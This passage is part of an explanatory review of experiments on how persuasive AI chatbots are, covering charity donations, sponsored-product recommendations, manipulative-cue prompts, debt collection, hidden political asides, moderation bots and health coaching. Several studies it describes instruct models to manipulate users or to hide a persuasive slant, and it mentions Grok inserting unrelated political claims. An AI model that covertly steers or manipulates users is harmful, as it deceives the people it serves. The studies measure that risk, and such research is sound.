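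The result for the information prompt is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, saw the same pattern twice, and registered the analysis for the second experiment in advance. Rankings from opinion experiments, whether of prompts, of models or of humans against AI, may therefore not hold when the goal is action.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

The ranking did hold when humans competed against AI. After their three experiments comparing AI with expert humans at changing opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth, on donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and paid them £140 an hour. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or the AI for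 about ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than a control group that had chatted about something else. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more, over three times the canvassers' effect. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated about 13p more.

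The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain than the ratio of their effects. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. Assuming the 14.7p difference is right, the AI was more than ten times as effective as the canvassers if their effect was 1.5p, and a little over twice as effective if it was 11.6p.

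Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including help with planning when to act, which it had not been prompted to give. As the researchers point out, people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly. This makes the ratings poor evidence of how the AI persuaded people. The experiment also tested only one prompt, so it can't show whether facts about the effect of a gift raise more money than an emotional appeal would.

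About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. AppcoUK's earlier campaigns for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Nobody knows whether the AI would keep its advantage with gifts that large, or over canvassers who meet donors in person.

### Sponsored books

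People who use a shopping chatbot have already decided to look for a product, so the chatbot needs only to influence which one they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. For each participant, the software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and recommended books.

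| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

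A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

The instruction to persuade mattered much more than the conversation itself. A chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first did about as well as the search page. The often-quoted tripling compared with search needs careful interpretation because search advertising was a weak baseline. Putting sponsored books at the top of the search results had no detectable effect in this experiment.

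The labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues ran the conditions with labels and with hidden intent two weeks after the others, with new participants, so comparisons with the earlier conditions are slightly less reliable than those within a single experiment.

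The model was less effective when it had to hide its intent because it promoted the sponsored books less. It described them in 67 more words than the other books when told simply to persuade, but in only 29 more when told to be subtle. The instruction to be subtle also led it to give fewer warnings about rival books. Such warnings and unenthusiastic descriptions of the rivals were the tactics most closely linked to success, ahead of praise for the sponsored book. This is a correlation, since the model chose its own tactics in each conversation, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks only what a chatbot says about the sponsor's product will miss part of the persuasion.

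The researchers then offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chatbot created genuine conviction. A more modest reading is that people wanted the promoted books no less than others wanted books they had found themselves. In every condition, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Most participants didn't care much which book they got, and such people are easier to steer.

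After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, participants could choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three conditions with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. In the search group, the share hardly changed.

### Policy, funds and supplements

Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model covers more kinds of decision than any of these studies. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total. Participants either read one-sided cards or talked to one of the two versions of the model described earlier. The "explicit steering" version had instructions to use manipulative cues, and the "non-explicit steering" version had only a hidden goal.

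In the policy task, participants discussed questions such as police use of facial recognition and could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then keep a further bonus of about $1 or invest it in their chosen mix, where it might double, stay the same or halve. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

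The percentages below come from the published counts for all three countries together:

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to favouring the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
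| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching cover only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The differences between the groups in policy donations and in payments for supplements could be due to chance.

Among the three subjects, the chatbot's effect was by far the largest in finance, perhaps because a conversation explains unfamiliar funds better than cards do. In health, the model given only a goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening a preference that people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model's safety training may have made it stick rigidly to its instructions on health, and participants did rate it as repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive because they were written as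 reviews by other users.

The amounts people invested and paid are weaker evidence of the model's influence than they appear. Participants invested in their final mix of funds and paid for the supplement they finally preferred, whichever option the model had argued for. A rise in investing may therefore mean only that the conversation made people more confident in their own choice.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, but less likely to become more certain of their initial view. Americans donated more often than Britons in the policy task. However, the researchers combined everyone in each country for these comparisons, including people who had only read the cards. The results therefore show that people in different countries respond differently to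 such studies in general, but not where the chatbot was most effective.

### Manipulative cues and success

A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for the eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Despite this difference, results in the policy task were nearly the same for both.

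One likely reason is that both models also gave one-sided arguments for at least five exchanges, which may have produced most of the effect. Another is that some cues may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing with the model or acting accordingly. Conversations in which the model maligned another group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were more likely to change beliefs.

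These correlations are hard to interpret. A model may use guilt more when someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the guilt and the failure to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The second model, which served as the judge, was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

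The random assignment of prompts provides better evidence, and the results vary by subject. Instructing the model to manipulate made no clear difference in policy and little in finance, but in health it raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation produced that gain or the longer prompt just made the model less dull. Regulators and developers can therefore count cues to measure how often a model attempts manipulation, which matters in itself, but not how often it succeeds.

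### The price of acting

Nearly all of these actions required little of the participants. Signing meant giving a name and an email address and receiving some campaign emails. The donations came out of small bonuses that the researchers had just given the participants, and people give away a windfall more easily than their wages. Choosing between two books cost the participants nothing.

Some experiments included both a free choice and one that cost money, and the effect was usually smaller when people had to pay. The persuasive chatbot raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 34 points compared with one that only listed them first, but it did not make people more willing to give up a dollar for their book. In DeepMind's policy task, the model given only a goal outperformed the cards by 14 points at getting people to switch sides, five points at getting them to agree to sign,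 and two or three points at getting them to donate. The pattern did not always hold, since the AI moved a fifth of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. But a chatbot that gets one more person in five to sign a petition could have little effect on whether people set up a monthly donation, move their savings or get vaccinated.

### Collecting debts

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both people and AI to phone customers who had missed a payment. The average overdue payment was 1,128 yuan, or about $160. The AI sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, such as asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and answered from a script. Its voice was easy to recognise as synthetic. Like the human callers, it warned of the consequences of not paying and tried to get borrowers to promise to pay.

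Each month, the company randomly selected a tenth of certain new cases. Human callers handled half of them from the start. AI handled the other half for the first four days of calls, and humans took over from the sixth day after the due date. The company also left debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding to AI almost permanently. People took over debts just above this limit by day six, so the researchers could compare them with debts just below it.

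| Days overdue | Shortfall when AI called first and people took over | Shortfall when AI kept the case (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 12 points | |
| 10 | 2 points | |
| 30 | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points | 5 points |

The shortfalls are in percentage points of the overdue payment, adjusted for how late the money arrived. On day two, the AI collected a third less than the human callers did. The early gap for small debts is narrower partly because the AI also made many of the first calls about debts just above the limit.

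Borrowers were less willing to make promises to the AI and less likely to keep them. Among those who answered a first call, 44% promised the AI to pay, about 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human caller. However, the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers could also count promises for the next day. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points. People may feel no obligation to a machine, or find it less embarrassing to break a promise to one.

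Human callers also phoned more often and, for part of the period, were more likely to call the borrower's parents or colleagues. Neither difference fully explains the gap. The AI still collected about nine points less after the company stopped all early calls to these contacts, and Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer time between the AI's calls accounts for less than two points.

Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. When the first call came from an inexperienced person or at the weekend, the shortfall in repayment disappeared within days. The researchers suspect that contact with AI does lasting damage to the relationship, but they acknowledge that even the weaker human calls were much more effective than the AI's, so the comparison can't confirm this.

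This is the best experiment on debt collection because it measured what a very large number of real borrowers paid over a year. But the callers were scripted systems from 2021 to 2023, and the borrowers could hear that they were talking to a machine, whereas Save the Children's potential donors did not know whether they were chatting with a person. Knowing may matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines.

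Current language models might collect more than the scripted callers did. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes a benchmark and a specially trained model for negotiating with debtors. Most existing models succeeded in fewer than 75% of the benchmark's cases, but the debtors were simulated. AI can also help without speaking to borrowers. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm decided which borrowers to call, partly by finding clues in collectors' notes. Repayment was higher, with fewer calls, than when human collection officers decided.

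## Field experiments in everyday use

Researchers paid almost everyone in the opinion and donation experiments to talk to a persuasive chatbot. People who open a chatbot at home usually want a recipe, a translation or help with a spreadsheet, and most will never ask it to argue with them about politics.

### Getting people into the conversation

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for a three-minute video of a teacher.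 After adding the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with its usual methods. But they also concluded that the usual methods are much easier to expand. A campaign can buy more advertising slots, but only a limited number of people are willing to chat.

Few people may be willing to talk politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, repeats a figure of 73 willing people out of 8,000, or less than 1%. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world at all.

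On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there, without authorisation, over about four months. According to The Decoder, the comments earned 137 "deltas", or about eight per 100 comments. A poster gives a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The count has no control group, so it can't be compared with the effects in the experiments.

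### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to persuade. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve with more discreet persuasion.

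The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to get used to the assistant through tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Participants could also import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. Their average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

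In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people got the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also got the ordinary assistant, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

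The hidden instruction was for the model to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. Velez and his co-authors chose UBI because many Americans have no firm view of it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

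The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention of UBI. Reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks. But only 44% had seen an argument for the side that the researchers had assigned. For example, the assistant often listed the benefits of UBI before expressing doubts about it.

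| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The effect of the hidden arguments is about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how people feel about a candidate. It is barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale and indistinguishable from zero on the simpler measure of support. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. This is the first evidence on whether repeated attempts add up, but the test is weak because the average participant had only two or three conversations in which UBI came up.

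### Why so little remained

Low exposure is the obvious explanation, and simple arithmetic shows that it is not enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that everyone who saw a mention of UBI had moved as far as people did in the open conversation. The average across the group would then have been:

0.60 × 0.36 = 0.22 SD

Counting only the 44% who encountered an argument for the assigned side gives 0.16 SD. The measured effect was 0.034 SD, between a sixth and a fifth of these figures. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who received an argument because of the instruction, about half of those who answered the final survey. That effect was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

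The arguments must therefore have been much weaker. The sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden-argument conversation and 212 in an open one. For example, a man might ask how to stretch his pay after losing a shift. The assistant gives him a budget and adds that some people propose a monthly payment for everyone, which would help in weeks like this. He doesn't reply to that part, so the assistant never gets to answer his objections. The most persuasive conversations in the opinion experiments were full of checkable claims, and two sentences can hold very few of them.

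The researchers also used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings for persuasive asides. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third.

Some of the gap also comes from how the researchers measured the two effects. They asked about UBI a few minutes after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, three times the overall figure. These people were not a random subset, so this only hints that fading contributes to the gap. Demand effects may also have widened it, since participants in the open conversation answered the same questions just before and just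 after it. The difference in lasting influence is probably smaller than the tenfold difference measured.

### When the topic comes up anyway

An earlier test on the same platform gives a better idea of what a slanted assistant can do. In July, during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They randomly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms, or to give a balanced account, and told it not to reveal its slant. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

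The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and it covered a different subject, so its results are not strictly comparable with those on UBI. Still, the effect was about five times that of the hidden UBI arguments, even though the slant was just as secret. This time, the whole conversation was about the subject. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues fits this pattern, since even the chatbot that hid its intent could steer people who had come to choose a book. Tadepalli's flat "no" is therefore too strong. A hidden slant can change minds when users raise the subject themselves, though it is not yet known how often they do.

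People seem to discuss politics with chatbots only rarely. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, some weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. But a small share of all chatbot conversations is still a large number of conversations, and the researchers point out that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

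A company that wanted an effect larger than 0.034 SD could tell its chatbot to bring up politics more often or argue harder, but users might object. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not trust it less or send it fewer messages, though being paid for ten conversations a week gave them a reason to keep using it. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the discreet replies 0.41 SD higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

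The experiment covers one little-discussed policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on subjects where people have already taken sides. But their instruction was deliberately mild, and they did not use a model post-trained to persuade, so a company determined to persuade people might have a larger effect. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which may have made some of them more wary. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

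### Talking to people who post abuse

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour, rather than opinions as the UBI experiment did, and its participants were unpaid. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, including r/aww, which is devoted to cute pictures, and r/india. When moderators removed someone's comment and a widely used classifier also rated it as toxic, a bot invited the writer to chat. Of 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a chatbot or to a control group that heard nothing more. Because everyone had agreed to chat before being assigned, the two groups were equally willing to talk.

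The first version of the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Depending on the group, it then explained why the comment was inappropriate, told stories about the harm such comments do, or appealed to the community's rules. Many users found it condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" So the researchers wrote a more casual version that asked about online behaviour in general.

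| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility from the user | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations in which the user reflected on their behaviour | 12% | 34% |
| Effect on having another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −13.2 to 8.4 | −8.0 to 8.5 |

The gentler version had better conversations, but with fewer people. Based on the number of people who answered the chatbot's first question, either version would have produced about two reflective conversations per 100 invitations if everyone who accepted had received a chatbot.

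Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They measured the comments' average toxicity, the share that were clearly toxic, and how much people posted. They also recorded whether moderators removed another comment and, for the second version, whether Reddit suspended the account. None of these outcomes differed significantly between the people who got a chatbot and the control group, and no style of conversation did better than the others.

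Foote and colleagues consider several explanations. People may have expressed regret because it seemed the right thing to say. They may also have meant it but not followed through, which is plausible because many already knew that their behaviour was wrong. Users with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so those who had good conversations with it may have had little bad behaviour to change. The researchers also consider whether some users improved while others got worse, but people who had reflective conversations changed no more than people who had hostile ones.

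The null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. About 60 to 70% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks, and the intervals in the table include a drop of eight points or more. The study could not have detected an effect as small as the one on UBI. The chatbots were also simple by current standards. They ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between August 2023 and April 2024, had one conversation with each person, typically with three messages from each side, and never followed up. The successful petition chatbots asked people to do one thing straight away, whereas these users would have had to restrain themselves for a month, every time someone annoyed them.

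### Chatbots that people open in order to change

Neither experiment tested a product that people use because they want to change. The voters in the UBI study wanted help with their own tasks, and the assistant worked against their existing views without telling them. The Reddit users got an unsolicited invitation just after moderators had removed something the users wrote.

The 0.034 SD effect from eight weeks of asides doesn't show how much a stop-smoking chatbot could help its users. Such a chatbot can raise the subject every day, without waiting for an opening or keeping its arguments to two sentences. It may still have trouble reaching its users, because many people soon stop opening such apps. Even people who want to stop smoking may not manage to.

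## Trials of chatbots for exercise, diet, smoking and vaccination

An app for walking or quitting smoking has to get people to act repeatedly, often for months, on a decision they have already made. Trials of these apps mostly find small benefits, and the best of the year-long trials tested an app that doesn't hold conversations.

### Small average effects

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) pooled randomised trials with adolescents and young adults, mostly aged 15 to 39. Across nine outcomes from six trials, chatbots improved health behaviours by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19).

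In the invented walking trial, where step counts had a standard deviation of 3,000, an effect of 0.11 SD would be 330 extra steps a day (interval 90 to 570), or three to four minutes of walking. About 54% of the control group would walk less than the average chatbot user, and if 30% of the control group reached a daily target, about 34% of the chatbot group would. Few people would notice such a change in themselves. A health service might still want that change across a million people if it cost almost nothing, but none of the trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed analysed cost-effectiveness.

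The figure is a poor guide to exercise or diet because the behaviours it covers include stress management, mindfulness, coping with pain and quitting smoking. The effect was smaller when the control group got another activity than when it got nothing. Feng and colleagues judged 25 of the 31 trials in their wider review to be at high risk of bias, often because participants reported their own results or because many dropped out. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

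The results of the 2026 review of 43 studies by Fu and colleagues appear more favourable, with improvements in 98 of 120 comparisons. But this count includes differences too small to be statistically significant, and if chatbots had no effect, about half of the comparisons would favour them by chance. Only 14 of the studies were randomised, and some of the others compared people before and after using a chatbot, so their results included improvements that would have happened anyway.

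Fu and colleagues classed the effect as moderate or larger, meaning above 0.5, in 43 of the 120 comparisons. They applied this threshold to odds ratios as well as to standardised effects. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a chatbot with no effect could be classed as having a moderate one. Results also varied by behaviour. Body mass index, for instance, did not change significantly in studies that measured it after 6, 24 and 48 weeks.

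*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh, Olds and colleagues, 2023) found that chatbots increased physical activity and fruit and vegetable consumption and improved sleep. But only 11 of the 19 studies were randomised trials, the median length was six weeks, and the reviewers rated 14 as weak. *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) accepted only randomised trials of chatbots that could handle free text, and found seven. Results for adults' diet and exercise were inconsistent, and the trials found no effect on children. Both smoking trials found a benefit.

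### Prompts to walk

Exercise prompts are easier to study than whole coaching programmes because their effect should show within minutes. In a micro-randomised trial, the software decides at random, often several times a day, whether to send a prompt. Researchers compare the same people's steps after a prompt and after no prompt, so a few dozen participants can provide thousands of comparisons. They usually measure activity only over the next half hour, which doesn't show whether people walk less later to make up for it.

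HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, is the best-known example. According to Song and colleagues, prompts in an early HeartSteps trial raised step counts at once, but the gains shrank over time. A later version used reinforcement learning to decide when to send a suggestion. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports results from its first eight users. They averaged 288 steps in the half hour after each possible prompt time during an initial week without suggestions, and 413 afterwards. Seven of the eight increased their steps. There was no control group, so the researchers could not separate the algorithm's effect from that of better weather or a new gadget.

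Song and colleagues' own trial, which combined a bandit algorithm with a language model, measured what people thought of the messages. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. They preferred messages the language model wrote for them to fixed ones, and messages about the benefits of exercise to messages about the harms of inactivity. Messages were about as acceptable when the bandit chose their type as when the language model did. Changes in motivation over the month were small and uncertain, and step count was not a main outcome.

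*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a much larger deployment, in which an algorithm chose health messages for individual users and sent 1.12 million messages in 12 weeks. Members of a physical activity programme who got the messages walked 6.2% more than members who didn't, or about 180 steps a day. Among people also in a second programme, the difference was 1.9%, or about 70 steps a day. Users opened only 13% of the messages. Those who opened more messages also walked more, but this may be because keen walkers are more interested in messages about walking.

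### A diabetes programme without a coach

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated programme with human coaches for a year. The 368 participants were overweight or obese American adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range. The researchers randomly referred half to an app and half to a remote course with a human coach. The course began with 16 weekly sessions, followed by less frequent ones.

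To count as a success, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below the diabetic threshold of 6.5%. They also had to do one of the following within the year:

- lose at least 5% of their weight
- lose at least 4% and exercise for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

In the app group, 31.7% of participants succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-led group. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points, and they ruled out any shortfall larger than 8.2 points (the one-sided 95% limit). This is strong evidence that the app was not drastically worse, but a shortfall of eight points would still mean about a quarter fewer successes. Research staff weighed the participants and tested their blood, and wrist monitors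 recorded exercise, so the results don't depend on self-reports.

Part of the app's result may be due to its being easier to start. After referral, 93% of the app group began their programme, compared with 83% of the human-led group. This is an advantage for a doctor deciding where to send patients, but it means the trial doesn't directly compare the two kinds of coaching among people who receive them.

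The trial also lacked an untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded without either programme. An earlier trial suggests that the number may not be small. It compared Alive-PD, an automated programme of emails, web pages and phone messages, with usual care. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that over six months HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 points with usual care. The fall with usual care was close to the 0.2 points that counted as success in the later trial. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it says the app "reduced the risk of diabetes". The trial measured progress towards benchmarks associated with lower risk, and it couldn't show how much of that progress was due to the app.

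*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, classifies the app as "conversational/adaptive AI", but it is not a chatbot. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that sends notifications based on the user's weight, meals, movements, location and calendar. The app also tracks weight and exercise, offers lessons and leaderboards, and comes with a digital scale. After a year, half of the surveyed users agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, and 45 to 47% said the same of weight and exercise tracking. Only 29% said the same of the notifications, the feature that uses AI most directly.

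People can misjudge what influenced them, and a notification may work even if nobody remembers it. Still, the ratings are consistent with a scale and a graph having produced much of the effect. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of 11 studies, found only two small feasibility or process studies of actual chatbots for diabetes prevention.

### Smoking and breath tests

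Researchers can test smokers' claims that they have quit, because tobacco leaves traces in breath and body fluids. The larger of the two smoking trials that Chen, Hu and colleagues reviewed took place in 34 primary care centres in Spain. The researchers assigned 242 smokers to a chatbot and 271 to usual care, and checked biochemically whether they had stopped. However, 55% of the participants dropped out, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers counted them.

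Chen, Hu and colleagues judge that the chatbot helped. Fu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.84 for the same trial and conclude that the chatbot lowered the odds of quitting. But 0.84 is probably the logarithm of the odds ratio, mislabelled as the ratio itself. The confidence interval around an odds ratio normally extends further above the ratio than below it, but theirs, from 0.31 to 1.37, is symmetrical, as the interval around a logarithm would be. A positive logarithm would mean that the chatbot raised the odds of quitting, which would agree with the other review.

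The apparent mistake also affects their conclusion that longer programmes work better, which they infer by contrasting the 24-week Spanish trial with a 48-week trial that reported a figure of 1.01. If both figures are logarithms, both trials favour the chatbot and the contrast largely disappears. The longer trial also tested a combined package of medication and a digital programme with an activity tracker as well as a chatbot.

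Smokers in the Spanish trial who used the chatbot intensively, with more than four contacts and over half an hour in total, were more likely to quit than those who used it less. Smokers in the usual-care group who had more contact with their clinic were also more likely to quit. The difference was larger in the chatbot group, which might mean that using the chatbot helps, or that only very determined smokers keep talking to it. The diabetes app's heaviest users, who opened it on more than 175 days, had 2.6 times the odds of success of the lightest users, but Lalani and colleagues point out that early weight loss may have encouraged people to keep opening the app.

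### Parents and the HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers and some throat cancers. A vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers, but many parents hesitate to have their children vaccinated. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could persuade these parents.

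The 1,297 participants lived in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom and had a child who was eligible for the vaccine but had not, as far as they knew, received it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on average. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group got no message. Another read information from their own country's health authority for at least three minutes. The other two groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One chatbot replied in GPT-4o's usual style, and the other wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

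| Change in intention compared with no message | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | +13.5 points | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | +3.3 (not significant) | +3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 (not significant) |

Neither chatbot did better than the leaflet, and the one with short replies did worse immediately after the session. This comparison is a useful check on the opinion experiments, most of which compared a persuasive chatbot with a chat about something else. The amount of text may explain part of the pattern, as it seems to in those experiments. The chatbot with short replies wrote 373 words on average, the other wrote 821, and the leaflets had 589 to 680. But the chatbot with longer replies did no better than an existing web page, even though it had information on each parent's main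 objection and could answer questions.

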